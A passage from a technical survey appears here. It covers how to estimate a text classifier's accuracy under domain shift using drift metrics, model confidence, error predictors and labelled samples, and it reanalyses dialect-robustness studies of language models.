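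For each model they fitted the regression on its source domain only. They compared their three scores with three earlier metrics that use only the texts and a public model: the Jensen-Shannon divergence between word frequencies, the cross-entropy over all words (including function words), and the embedding distance before fine-tuning. The percentages of the no-drop baseline's error that remained were:

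| Metric | Categories | Years | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 98.4 | 106.2 | 118.8 |
| Cross-entropy over all words | 71.4 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
| Embedding distance before fine-tuning | 93.6 | 91.8 | 107.5 |
| These three together | 70.3 | 142.1 | 99.8 |
| Vocabulary drift | 51.8 | 105.8 | 81.5 |
| Structural drift | 91.4 | 146.1 | 80.6 |
| Semantic drift | 58.4 | 110.4 | 79.1 |
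| Vocabulary, structural and semantic drift together | 52.4 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| Embedding distance after fine-tuning | 81.9 | 236.7 | 141.9 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence was almost useless here, although it correlated well with the loss in sentiment analysis when Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues compared whole datasets. A single review contains too few distinct words for its word frequencies to resemble those of any large collection.

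The ranking results look very different. The AUC on new domains was:

| Metric | Categories | Years | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier metric based on texts and a public model | 0.558 | 0.559 | 0.512 |
| Vocabulary, structural and semantic drift together | 0.601 | 0.596 | 0.531 |
| Embedding distance after fine-tuning | 0.822 | 0.834 | 0.683 |

Suppose that 5 per cent of a classifier's answers are wrong and that a team checks the riskiest tenth of the texts by hand. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, the team would catch nearly half of the errors with an AUC of 0.82, about 17 per cent with 0.60 and about 12 per cent with 0.53. Checking a random tenth would catch 10 per cent.

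Chang and colleagues therefore recommend using the embedding distance after fine-tuning to flag individual texts, and using their three scores to estimate accuracy or when the model's internals are unavailable.

### How large the improvement is

Together, the three scores reduced the baseline's error by at least 15 per cent on every dataset, which no other metric did. But vocabulary drift alone was slightly better on product categories, and structural or semantic drift alone was slightly better on MNLI. The combination had a clear advantage only on the split by year, where each score alone did worse than assuming no loss.

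Combining metrics doesn't guarantee improvement. On the same data, the three earlier metrics left 142.1 per cent of the error when combined and at most 106.2 per cent when used individually. The practical argument for using all three scores is that a team with labels in one domain can't tell in advance which score will work best.

Percentages also hide how small the losses were. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.04 points across categories, 0.20 across years and 1.83 across MNLI sources, with standard deviations of 1.02, 0.57 and 2.91. The no-drop baseline's RMSE is the square root of the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, so the relative errors convert to percentage points:

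| Prediction | Categories | Years | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drop | 1.46 | 0.60 | 3.44 |
| The true average drop, for every domain | 1.02 | 0.57 | 2.91 |
| Best single earlier metric | 1.04 | 0.55 | 3.33 |
| Vocabulary, structural and semantic drift together | 0.76 | 0.51 | 2.78 |
| Embedding distance after fine-tuning | 1.19 | 1.43 | 4.88 |

For someone monitoring a sentiment classifier from year to year, using the three scores would reduce the typical error of the accuracy estimate from 0.60 to 0.51 points, an improvement too small to affect most decisions.

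Much of the year-to-year variation may also be chance, which no drift metric can predict. Each year had 5,000 test reviews. If the classifiers were right about 95 per cent of the time, the difference in accuracy between two such tests would have a standard deviation of 0.44 points even if nothing had changed, not far below the 0.57 that Chang and colleagues observed.

The second row of the table shows how much a team would gain by predicting the average drop for every domain. On MNLI this constant guess has an error of 2.91 points, and the three scores improved on it by only 0.13. Most of their advantage over the no-drop baseline there could come from predicting some loss everywhere, rather than from distinguishing harmful shifts from harmless ones. Vocabulary drift, for example, had an AUC of 0.500 on MNLI, so it could not rank texts at all, but it still removed 18.5 per cent of the no-drop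 baseline's error. On product categories the three scores beat the constant guess by a wider margin, with an error of 0.76 points against 1.02. The comparison is a little unfair to the three scores, because finding the average drop requires labels from several domains, while their regression uses labels from only one.

The paper's main result is a 16.8 per cent reduction in error. This appears to be the average of the reductions on three datasets, each relative to the best single earlier metric on that dataset: 26.6 per cent for categories, 7.6 for years and 16.3 for MNLI. In percentage points, the reductions are about 0.28, 0.04 and 0.54. Picking the best earlier metric after seeing the results favours the earlier metrics, so the improvement is probably real, though small in absolute terms.

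The experiment's design helped keep the losses small. Chang and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative reviews in every category and year, which removes label shift, and they gave every year the same mix of categories. The data a deployed classifier receives isn't controlled in these ways. They also warn that the results for semantic drift may be too optimistic, because that measure uses embeddings from the same pretrained RoBERTa that they fine-tuned as the classifier.

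Any method of estimating accuracy is hard to test when accuracy falls only slightly. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, classifier accuracy across 15 Amazon categories had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, and most estimation methods ranked the categories poorly. Artificially widening the gaps between domains raised the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

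The two regression methods were tested under different conditions, so their errors are not directly comparable. Elsahar and Gallé's best average error on sentiment was 2.15 points. That was useful for their recurrent networks, whose accuracy losses varied widely, but on Chang and colleagues' product categories, a method with that error would do worse than assuming no loss at all. A more robust model loses less accuracy, so an estimate of the loss must be more precise to be useful.

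### Predicting the quality of summaries

Unlike a classifier's answer, which is right or wrong, a summary can be better or worse in many ways. *DA-Pred* (Afzal, Matthes and Fabbri, 2025) extended dataset-level regression to summaries written by the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1, using 14 datasets from medicine, science, law, government, news and conversation.

Their 392 data points are moves from one setting to another. Most tests of this kind only change the domain, but here a move can also go from the original model to a version fine-tuned on the same data, so that a team can estimate whether fine-tuning is worth the expense. The regression predicts the change in a weighted average of several quality scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, where a negative value means worse summaries. It uses three groups of features:

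- **Similarity between the two datasets**, measured by shared vocabulary, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between word frequencies and the cosine similarity between embeddings.
- **Difficulty of the texts**, measured by the entropy of their word frequencies and by how long and deeply nested their grammatical relations are.
- **Quality of the model's summaries on the source dataset.** This group includes ROUGE, which counts word sequences shared with a human summary, a score for factual accuracy, and ratings of qualities such as coherence and relevance by another language model, GPT-4o-mini.

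None of the features requires human summaries for the target dataset. Afzal and colleagues also built a baseline that used only word-based and syntactic features and predicted only the change in ROUGE.

They recommend ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. In cross-validation, it had an average absolute error of 0.03 and an R² of 0.92, meaning it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the changes. The baseline's R² was 0.41.

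These figures overstate how well drift predicts quality. The two regressions predict different quantities, so their R² values are not directly comparable. Their RMSEs are much closer, at 0.19 and 0.23. An RMSE of 0.19 is also surprisingly high given an average error of 0.03. If both figures are right, most predictions were very close, but at least one was off by about 1, half the length of the scale.

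The source scores also make the task easier, because they are both inputs to the regression and part of the change it predicts. If source and target scores were independent and equally variable, the source score alone would account for half of the variation in the difference between them. A model that does exceptionally well on one dataset will usually do worse on the next, however similar the texts are. With only 14 datasets, a dataset in the test data will also usually appear in the training data as part of another pair, unless the researchers prevent it.

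The choice of features supports the same conclusion. Afzal and colleagues repeatedly selected the most useful features and counted how often each appeared. Coherence and consistency on the source appeared most often, 12 times each, followed by relevance, factual accuracy and ROUGE. All eight features on their list were scores for the source summaries, and none measured the distance between datasets. In the baseline, vocabulary overlap was among the most frequent features, tied with ROUGE at 6 times. Vocabulary overlap was therefore useful when few other features were available, but it dropped off the list once the regression included better measures of how well the model was writing.

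A check on four new datasets gave encouraging results. Eight people with graduate degrees in the relevant fields scored the changes in quality, and the averages over 25 samples were close to the predictions:

| New dataset | Predicted change | Change according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Language-processing papers | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Recent news | 0.07 | 0 |
| Legal cases from India and the UK | −0.23 | −0.3 |
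| Medical research articles | −0.86 | −0.9 |

The regression correctly distinguished the two datasets that showed little change from the two that showed a loss. But four averages are not much evidence, and the people agreed with each other only moderately (correlation 0.4).

Such predictions may not carry over to new domains. *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (2026) describes a method that estimates performance on a new task from known results on tasks with similar wording, but similar wording did not guarantee similar performance. For example, chemistry and engineering had similar texts, but language models performed differently on the two.

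*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested transfer between domains, but it uses "drift" to mean the deviation of a model's answers, which it also calls "fidelity deviation". A regression was trained to predict this deviation from text features in five domains, then tested on a sixth. An R² of zero means that predictions are no better than always guessing the average. R² ranged from −0.19 to 0.05 when the test domain was coding, conversation, mathematics, reasoning or specialist knowledge. It was higher for safety questions, at 0.26, possibly because refusals and hedging are easy to recognise from their wording.

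## Checking drift against the model's own confidence, error predictors and a few labels

A regression on drift scores is one way to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new text. Another is to use the classifier's own confidence, which may fall when the text becomes unfamiliar. A second model can also predict which answers are wrong, or people can label a sample of the new texts. A drift metric is worth using only if it estimates accuracy better than these methods or works where they are unavailable.

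### Three estimates from the same confidence scores

If a classifier is calibrated on the target texts, its average confidence on them equals its accuracy. Rescaling its probabilities to fit labelled source texts, usually by temperature scaling, does not guarantee that it will be calibrated on the target texts.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed the difference of confidences, which allows for some overconfidence:

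1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out source texts.
2. Calculate its average confidence on those texts and on the target texts.
3. Subtract the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy.

They also tried a version that uses regression over several labelled datasets, as Elsahar and Gallé did, to predict the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence.

Garg and colleagues use a threshold instead of an average:

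1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out source texts.
2. Find the threshold for which the share of source texts with higher confidence equals that accuracy.
3. Take the share of target texts above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a classifier is right on 90 per cent of blender reviews, its average confidence on them is 0.95, and 90 per cent of them have a confidence above 0.80. On guitar reviews, its average confidence is 0.91, and 82 per cent are above 0.80. The three methods give different estimates:

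| Method | Estimated accuracy on guitar reviews | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 91% | The classifier is calibrated on the target |
| Difference of confidences | 90 − (95 − 91) = 86% | It is equally overconfident on source and target |
| Confidence threshold | 82% | The source threshold is also right for the target |

The threshold method estimates accuracy correctly only when the number of wrong answers above the threshold equals the number of right answers below it. The choice of threshold ensures this on the source data, but the two numbers may differ on the target data.

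### Early tests on images and text

The first tests of these methods were mostly on images. Guillory and colleagues took 12 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on six related datasets, including sketches and video frames. Accuracy fell by 23 points on average. Predictions of accuracy from average confidence were off by 9.2 points, compared with 7.2 for the difference of confidences and 5.0 for its regression version.

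Guillory and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the fall in accuracy from distances between datasets, using artificially altered images such as blurred ones. On the natural datasets, maximum mean discrepancy had an error of about 10 points, and the proxy A-distance did barely better than assuming no fall. When the new images were also artificially altered, most of the distances worked well, and one matched the difference of confidences, with an error of 3.9 points. The distances were therefore useful mainly when the new shift resembled the shifts used to fit the regressions.

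Garg and colleagues included two text datasets, Amazon reviews and online comments that a classifier labels as toxic or not. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on each. The average errors, in percentage points after temperature scaling, were:

| Method | Amazon reviews | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 2.3 | 11.0 |
| Confidence threshold | 1.6 | 7.1 |
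| Disagreement between two models | 17.9 | 16.7 |

The threshold had the lowest error on both datasets. But an error of 1.6 points would be no better than assuming no loss of accuracy on Chang and colleagues' product categories, where that assumption was typically off by 1.46 points. The threshold's error was also larger when image classes included varieties of object absent from the training data, ranging from about 7 to 18 points, compared with 4 to 10 points for familiar varieties.

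### Disagreement between models

The method in the last row of the table needs no confidence scores. A team trains two classifiers on the same source data with different random settings, runs both on the target, and estimates the error as the share of texts on which they disagree.

When there are two possible labels and both classifiers have the same error rate, their disagreement rate equals that error rate only if they share exactly half of their mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 20 per cent of texts. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so if they make the same mistakes, they never disagree and the estimated error is zero. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 per cent of texts. Two versions of DistilBERT start from the same pretrained model, so they may share many more than half of their mistakes, which could explain the estimate's large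 errors on text.

Another approach sets an upper limit on the target error by finding the worst plausible disagreement with the deployed classifier. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) builds on a method that trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed one on source texts and disagree with it as much as possible on target texts. The limit is the source error, plus the critic's rate of disagreement on the target, minus its rate on the source, plus an allowance for sampling error. It resembles Ben-David and colleagues' bound but can be much tighter because it applies to one particular classifier.

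The limit holds if the critic's disagreement with the deployed classifier increases from source to target by at least as much as the true labels' disagreement does. In practice, the method also assumes that one labelling rule is correct for both domains, which excludes concept shift. Mishra and Liu modify the method to require less disagreement on target texts that resemble source texts, because the classifier is probably about as reliable on them as on the source.

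They tested their method on one text dataset, the online comments, with comments tagged as mentioning Black people as the target. Accuracy was about 75 per cent on the source and 65 per cent on the target. The original method put the lower limit on target accuracy at 58 per cent, and theirs put it at 63 per cent. On image datasets with ordinarily trained models, their estimate was at or below the true accuracy in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for the confidence threshold and 16 per cent for the difference of confidences. However, its average error was 11.9 points, against 6.6 for the confidence threshold. Their method suits a team for which overestimating accuracy is much worse than underestimating it.

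### Confidence that stays high when accuracy falls

Moreo (2025) proved in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that a perfect method for calibrating a classifier on the target data would also give its accuracy there, and vice versa. Estimating accuracy is therefore no easier in principle than calibrating without labels.

Moreo also trained sentiment classifiers on film or business reviews and gradually replaced the test reviews with ones from another collection. Calibration tended to get worse as the share of unfamiliar reviews rose. Four methods designed to keep classifiers calibrated under shift did no better overall than ordinary calibration on source data, though three of them did consistently better when the shift was from business reviews to film reviews.

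For language models that solve problems step by step, agreement can be a better measure of confidence than word probabilities. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared the two on mathematics problems when the language changed. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 for the agreement-based score and 0.14 for word probabilities. A version that learned to predict agreement from word probabilities was less reliable under shift, probably because the relation between the two differs between datasets.

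Confidence can overestimate accuracy on the target even when the model is perfectly calibrated on the source. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers every question with a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80 per cent of the time, but whose mistakes all come from confusing minutes with hours. If such questions make up 20 per cent of the source and 40 per cent of the target, accuracy falls to 60 per cent, while average confidence and the difference of confidences both still give an estimate of 80 per cent.

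Similarly, *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that reweighting the source data with the model's internal representation of each text corrects only for the part of the shift that the representation captures.

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a detector of AI-generated text was severely overconfident on kinds of text it had not been trained to classify. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on nine kinds of text, such as news and restaurant reviews, and tested it on a tenth. Repeating this for all ten kinds gave 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written test texts. For 99.4 per cent of them, the detector put the probability of machine authorship at 0.05 or below, or at 0.95 or above. Only 69 per cent of these near-certain answers were right. Almost all the mistakes were on human-written texts, 60.4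 per cent of which the detector gave a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written.

Methods based on average confidence would have missed this. The detector's average confidence must have been at least 0.947, which would overestimate accuracy by about 25 points or more. Because average confidence cannot exceed 1, it could have fallen by at most about 5 points from its level on the familiar texts. If accuracy on those texts was about 89 per cent, as in a similar test, the difference of confidences would put accuracy on the new texts at 84 per cent or higher.

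ROC AUC also understated the failure. It averaged 0.934 on unfamiliar kinds of text, against 0.982 in a test on familiar ones. A human text scored 0.96 and a machine text scored 0.99 count as correctly ranked, even though the detector labels both as machine-written. At a threshold that falsely flags 1 per cent of human texts, the detector caught 80.1 per cent of machine texts in the familiar setting and 58.8 per cent in the unfamiliar one. Even 58.8 per cent is optimistic, because finding that threshold requires known human texts from the new domain.

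Shen and colleagues adapted a version of the detector with twenty labelled texts from the new domain, ten human and ten machine, which raised the share of machine texts caught to 62.5 per cent. Combining the adapted and original detectors raised the share to 69.0 per cent.

### Error predictors for cities and products

An error predictor is a second model that estimates whether the deployed model's answer is correct. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz and colleagues (2025) tested whether error predictors can put domains in order of accuracy:

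1. Train or prompt a classifier with labelled texts from one domain.
2. Record which of its answers are right and which are wrong.
3. Train a second model to recognise the wrong answers, or show a language model examples of right and wrong answers and ask it to judge new ones.
4. Apply the second model to the other domains, and take the share of answers it judges correct as the estimated accuracy of each.

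They used two datasets. One has over 14,000 tweets from 15 US cities, labelled as offensive or not. The other has Amazon reviews from 15 product categories, with 1,000 positive, 1,000 neutral and 1,000 negative reviews in each. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy, averaged over the 15 choices of training domain:

| Method | Cities | Products |
|---|---|---|
| "Semantic drift" baseline | 0.042 | 0.302 |
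| Zero-shot baseline | 0.253 | 0.157 |
| RoBERTa error predictor | 0.419 | −0.057 |
| Linear error predictor | 0.126 | 0.346 |
| GPT-4o-mini error predictor | 0.527 | −0.086 |
| Llama 3.1 8B error predictor | 0.625 | 0.392 |
| Gemma 3 12B error predictor | 0.635 | −0.015 |
| Qwen 3 32B error predictor | 0.314 | −0.139 |

For cities, most of the error predictors clearly beat both baselines. For products, only Llama and a simple linear model that counts word pairs beat the "semantic drift" baseline. Gemma had the highest correlation for cities but was useless for products, so success on one task is weak evidence of success on another.

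Rammouz and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the spread in true accuracy, which had a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points across cities and 1.5 across products. When domains have similar accuracy, small errors in the estimates can change their order. If the estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the expected correlation would be 2.8/√(2.8² + 3.5²), or 0.62, for cities and 1.5/√(1.5² + 3.5²), or 0.39, for products. These are almost exactly Llama's results, so the spread alone could explain its lower score on products.

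The spread explains the other language models' results less well. By the same calculation, Gemma's correlation should have fallen to about 0.4, not to zero. The negative averages could still be due to chance, because each ranking covers only about 14 domains. If there were no real relation, such correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.28, and averaging them would barely reduce that variation because every ranking contains nearly the same domains.

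Rammouz and colleagues widened the gaps between domains by adding errors. Rankings were more stable when they added the errors where the predictor had already flagged likely errors than when they added them at random. This confirms that the predictor has to identify the classifier's actual mistakes, but adding errors where the predictor had flagged them also guarantees that it does.

### What the "semantic drift" baseline measures

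The study contrasts error predictors with drift metrics such as Chang and colleagues', but its "semantic drift" baseline does not measure drift between training and deployment text. It compares the names of labels. For each text, it takes the embedding of the predicted label, such as "positive", and finds its highest cosine similarity to the embedding of any candidate label:

s = max over candidate labels y of cos(predicted label, y)

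The predicted label is normally one of the candidates, and its similarity to itself is 1. The formula as written therefore gives 1 for every text and domain, so it cannot rank them. The reported correlations vary by domain, which means the actual calculation must have differed from the formula. The paper also describes the baseline as comparing predicted labels with "reference" labels. If these are the correct labels, the method is not label-free.

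The correlations of 0.042 and 0.302 are therefore not evidence about vocabulary, structural or semantic drift as Chang and colleagues define them. The zero-shot baseline averages GPT-4o-mini's confidence in its own labels, so it doesn't test the deployed classifier's confidence either. The study shows that some error predictors can rank domains when accuracy varies enough, but not that they do so better than linguistic drift metrics or the methods based on the classifier's confidence.

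### Correcting an error predictor with labels

Error predictors make mistakes too, and a labelled sample can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) examines which corrections still work when accuracy changes. Suppose accuracy was 90 per cent in the labelled sample, and a language model acting as judge approved 95 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. On new data, it approves 72.5 per cent of answers. If its two approval rates have stayed the same, the accuracy is:

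(0.725 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.70

The shares of approved and rejected answers that are right depend on how common right answers are, so they change when accuracy does. In the labelled sample they were 97.7 per cent and 36 per cent. Using them to estimate accuracy on the new data gives 0.725 × 0.977 + 0.275 × 0.36, or about 81 per cent, which is 11 points too high. The rates at which the judge approves right and wrong answers can stay the same if the new data contain more wrong answers of the same kinds, but may change if the subject matter does.

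Labelling some of the target texts removes the need for that assumption. Dey and colleagues compare confidence scores using prediction-powered inference, which also works for accuracy. A team averages the error predictor's estimated probabilities over many unlabelled target texts, then adds the average difference between the true results and those probabilities on a labelled random sample. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

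### How much 400 labels reveal

Labelling a random sample of target texts requires no assumption about the kind of shift, and it also detects concept shift. The drawback is sampling error. If the true accuracy is p and the sample has n texts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 400 texts at 90 per cent accuracy, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points:

| Labelled texts | Standard error, in points | 95% margin of error, in points |
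|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | ±5.9 |
| 400 | 1.5 | ±2.9 |
| 1,600 | 0.75 | ±1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | ±0.6 |

With 400 labels, the standard error is larger than the average accuracy losses that Chang and colleagues were trying to predict, which were 1.04 points across product categories and 0.20 points across years. For product categories, assuming no loss was about as accurate as estimating the loss from 420 labelled texts, for a model that is 90 per cent accurate. Their three drift scores together had a typical error of 0.76 points, which would take about 1,560 labels to match.

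That comparison favours drift metrics because the shifts were mild and the researchers had removed label shift. A team with unlabelled text can't know whether its shift is equally mild. A small labelled sample is enough to detect a large fall in accuracy. If the AI-text detector's accuracy is 69 per cent, 100 labels give a standard error of 4.6 points, which is small enough to distinguish it clearly from 89 per cent.

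An error predictor makes the accuracy estimate from a few labels more precise. If its probabilities are calibrated and have a correlation of 0.5 with whether the answers are right, and there are many unlabelled texts, prediction-powered inference reduces the standard error for 400 labels from 1.5 to about 1.3 percentage points. About 130 extra labels would have the same effect. The labelled texts must be a random sample, though. A team that labels only the texts with the lowest confidence will underestimate overall accuracy unless it corrects for how it chose them.

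### Which method to use

A team that can label a few hundred target texts should do so whenever a loss of several points would matter or the correct labels may have changed. If it cannot get labels but can see the classifier's probabilities, the confidence threshold is a sensible first choice, because it takes little extra work and did best in Garg and colleagues' tests. The team should still check the method on at least one labelled dataset with a similar shift, because confidence can fail badly, as it did with the AI-text detector.

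Error predictors are more useful for a company that runs one classifier in many cities or markets and has to decide where to collect labels first. They can also work with a commercial model that returns answers without probabilities.

Drift metrics have the advantage when there are no model outputs, such as when a team is choosing training data before building a classifier. For very small drops in accuracy, they may also cost less than labeling the thousands of examples needed to measure the drop directly, but only if the team has tested them on similar shifts. They can also indicate whether vocabulary, grammar or word use has changed, which a fall in confidence does not.

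## Finding which linguistic change causes the errors

A text with a high structural drift score has unusual grammar, but the grammar may not be the reason a classifier mislabels it. Suppose a shop trains a classifier on laptop reviews and then uses it on chat messages about phones. The messages concern a different product, leave out more words, contain more sarcasm and are more often complaints. Topic, grammar, difficulty and label balance have all changed, so any of them could have caused a fall in accuracy.

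Correlations across domains rarely show which linguistic change causes the errors, because the same properties tend to change together in every domain. In Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues' sentiment data, for example, film reviews differed from product reviews and were also harder to classify. A structural score could correlate well with lost accuracy just because the domains with unusual grammar also have unfamiliar topics.

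### Rewriting one property at a time

Researchers can separate these causes by changing one property of each test item without changing its meaning, for example by rewriting "Everyone loves dogs" as "Dogs are loved by everyone". The topic and the correct answer stay the same, so any difference between the model's scores on the two versions must come from the rewrite.

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this method, with separate tests for spelling, syntax, negation, style, dialect and other properties. GPT-4o writes the altered texts. For classification tasks, people check that each text is fluent and contains the intended change. They also relabel it, because some changes, such as adding "not", can alter the correct answer.

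Their score is the percentage of items on which a model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If rewriting 100 reviews turns 10 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right, the score is 18, though accuracy falls by only 2 points. The score can be high even when accuracy rises. In named entity recognition, the most revealing test replaced names with ones from less familiar regions, and in most cases the models found the new names more easily. Overall, fluent changes of syntax or style affected the models more than random letter errors did, but the effects differed greatly between tasks.

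### Six varieties of English

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern English by rewriting questions from Standard American English. They used a program called Multi-VALUE, which applies grammar rules from a linguistic atlas. For example, the zero copula rule leaves out a form of "to be", turning "She is always studying" into "She always studying".

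The questions came from three benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from Google users), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects). The program changed only the questions, not the answer options. The models were Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini, all small and now several generations old.

Pan and colleagues calculated each fall in accuracy in two ways, over all the questions that the program changed and over only those that the model had answered correctly in Standard American English. Singaporean English generally had the largest falls, in percentage points:

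| Model | BoolQ, all | BoolQ, correct only | SciQ, all | SciQ, correct only | MMLU, all | MMLU, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4.8 | 16.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.6 | 11.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.1 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 11.2 |

The study's headline figure, a fall of up to 20 per cent, matches the "correct only" results.

### How the selection inflates a fall

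Gemma 2B was exactly as accurate on MMLU in Singaporean English as in Standard American English, yet the selected questions show a fall of 21.6 points. The model answered 3,957 of the 11,612 changed questions correctly in the original wording. After the rewrite it got about 850 of these wrong, but it also got about as many others right that it had previously got wrong. The two calculations treat these gains differently:

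- Fall over all changed questions = (losses − gains) / all changed questions
- Fall over the selected questions = losses / questions originally answered correctly

The selected score covers only questions the model first answered correctly, so it starts at 100 per cent and can only fall. A model that guesses at random among four options, and guesses again after a harmless rewrite, would keep only a quarter of its right answers. Its selected score would fall by 75 points while its overall accuracy stayed at 25 per cent. Gemma 2B scored 34 per cent on MMLU, so many of its right answers were probably lucky guesses.

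Pan and colleagues prefer the selected questions because they show where a model can answer in one dialect but not in another. That is a reasonable aim, but their figure combines the effect of dialect with the model's general instability. Rewording the same questions within Standard American English would show how many answers change even when the dialect stays the same.

Where a dialect's rules change only some of the benchmark, the figures for all changed questions are also distorted by differences in difficulty. GPT-4o-mini's reported fall on MMLU in Chicano English is 6.1 points, from 71.5 to 65.4 per cent. But 71.5 per cent is its score on 11,672 questions, and the rules changed only 6,772 of them, which were harder to begin with. Based on the study's counts, its accuracy on those 6,772 questions in Standard American English was 66.5 per cent, so the rewrite lowered accuracy by about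 1.1 points. The rest of the reported fall comes from the difference in difficulty, which the method was supposed to remove. When scores are compared on the same questions, the largest fall for any dialect, model and benchmark is Mistral's 5.6 points on BoolQ.

### Which grammar rules carried the loss

Pan and colleagues also applied rules one at a time. They highlight three that several of the dialects always use where possible: using "it" in place of "there" ("Is it a difference between…"), dropping "to be" before a noun phrase, and using "y'all". They measured each rule's effect on questions where it applies and that the model originally answered correctly. Each rule alone accounted for at least 45 per cent of the fall in accuracy caused by the whole dialect on those questions. In the three American dialects they examined, the share was 64 to 85 per cent.

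A rule that does great damage where it applies may still matter little overall if it rarely applies. Multiplying each rule's average cost by the share of the 32,667 questions that it changes gives its effect on total accuracy:

| Rule | Cost where it applies, in points | Share of questions | Effect on total accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" for "there" | 3.11 | 5% | 0.16 |
| "Y'all" | 1.26 | 4% | 0.05 |
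| No "to be" before a noun phrase | 0.96 | 18% | 0.17 |
| Prepositional phrase moved to the front | 1.77 | 45% | 0.80 |
| Missing prepositions | 1.22 | 86% | 1.05 |

The last two rules belong to Indian and Singaporean English respectively, which helps explain why those dialects lost more accuracy. A team can do the same calculation on its own data, using the frequency of each feature in its new text.

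A regression over 535,239 answers also showed no single cause. All twelve categories of grammar rule had negative coefficients, eleven of them statistically significant. The largest were for adverbial clauses, tense and aspect, and pronouns.

Rules also interact. On questions that allowed all three of missing prepositions, missing "to be" and "one" as a relative pronoun, the rules separately lowered accuracy by 0.49, 0.34 and 0.38 points, a total of 1.21. Together they lowered it by 2.00 points, so they appear to make each other worse. On the questions the models first answered correctly, the separate falls add up to 8.25 points but the combined fall was only 5.77, which suggests the opposite. A likely reason is that the same unstable answers change under each rule, so adding the falls counts them more than once.

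### Single features in Egyptian Arabic

Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026), in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, compared two varieties of Egyptian Arabic, the prestigious Cairo dialect and the less prestigious Sa'idi dialect. They made versions of multiple-choice questions that differed in a single feature, such as the future-tense marker. They added a control version with a meaningless form in the same place, to test whether any unfamiliar form would do as much harm.

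Across three models and three benchmarks, replacing one Cairene feature with its Sa'idi form changed accuracy by −1.7 to +0.1 points. Replacing two or more at once lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 3.9 points. These effects are similar in size to the English ones. The meaningless forms usually lowered accuracy more than the Sa'idi forms did, by up to 2.7 points for one feature and 5.3 for several, so the models did not process Sa'idi as just noise.

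Eida and colleagues selected correct answers in both directions, which exposes the problem with selecting in only one. On one benchmark with 13,400 changed items, their percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

| Model | Right in Cairene only | Right in Sa'idi only | Fall over all items, in points | Fall on items right in Cairene, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-2-8B | 569 | 382 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
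| Llama 3.1 8B | 414 | 326 | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| NileChat-4B | 1,870 | 1,805 | 0.5 | 32 |

NileChat's answers were unstable. Its bias appears to be by far the strongest from the last column alone, but of the items it answered correctly in Sa'idi, it also got 31 per cent wrong in Cairene.

McNemar's test separates bias from instability. If a model answers b items correctly only in the first version and c only in the second, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The counts above give about 37 for Jais, 10 for Llama and 1.1 for NileChat. So NileChat, which has the largest selected fall, is the only one of the three without a significant loss on this benchmark.

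Because Eida and colleagues pooled all 24 features, their results don't show which one caused the errors. The words for "in", "on" and "which" make up 85 per cent of the changed items on this benchmark, so the average mostly reflects small changes to three very common words.

They also measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a Cairene sentence than to its Sa'idi and meaningless counterparts. Jais and NileChat both did so about 80 per cent of the time, but only Jais consistently lost accuracy. The probability a model assigns to sentences in a dialect is therefore a poor guide to how many more mistakes it makes in that dialect.

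### When a small distance goes with a large loss

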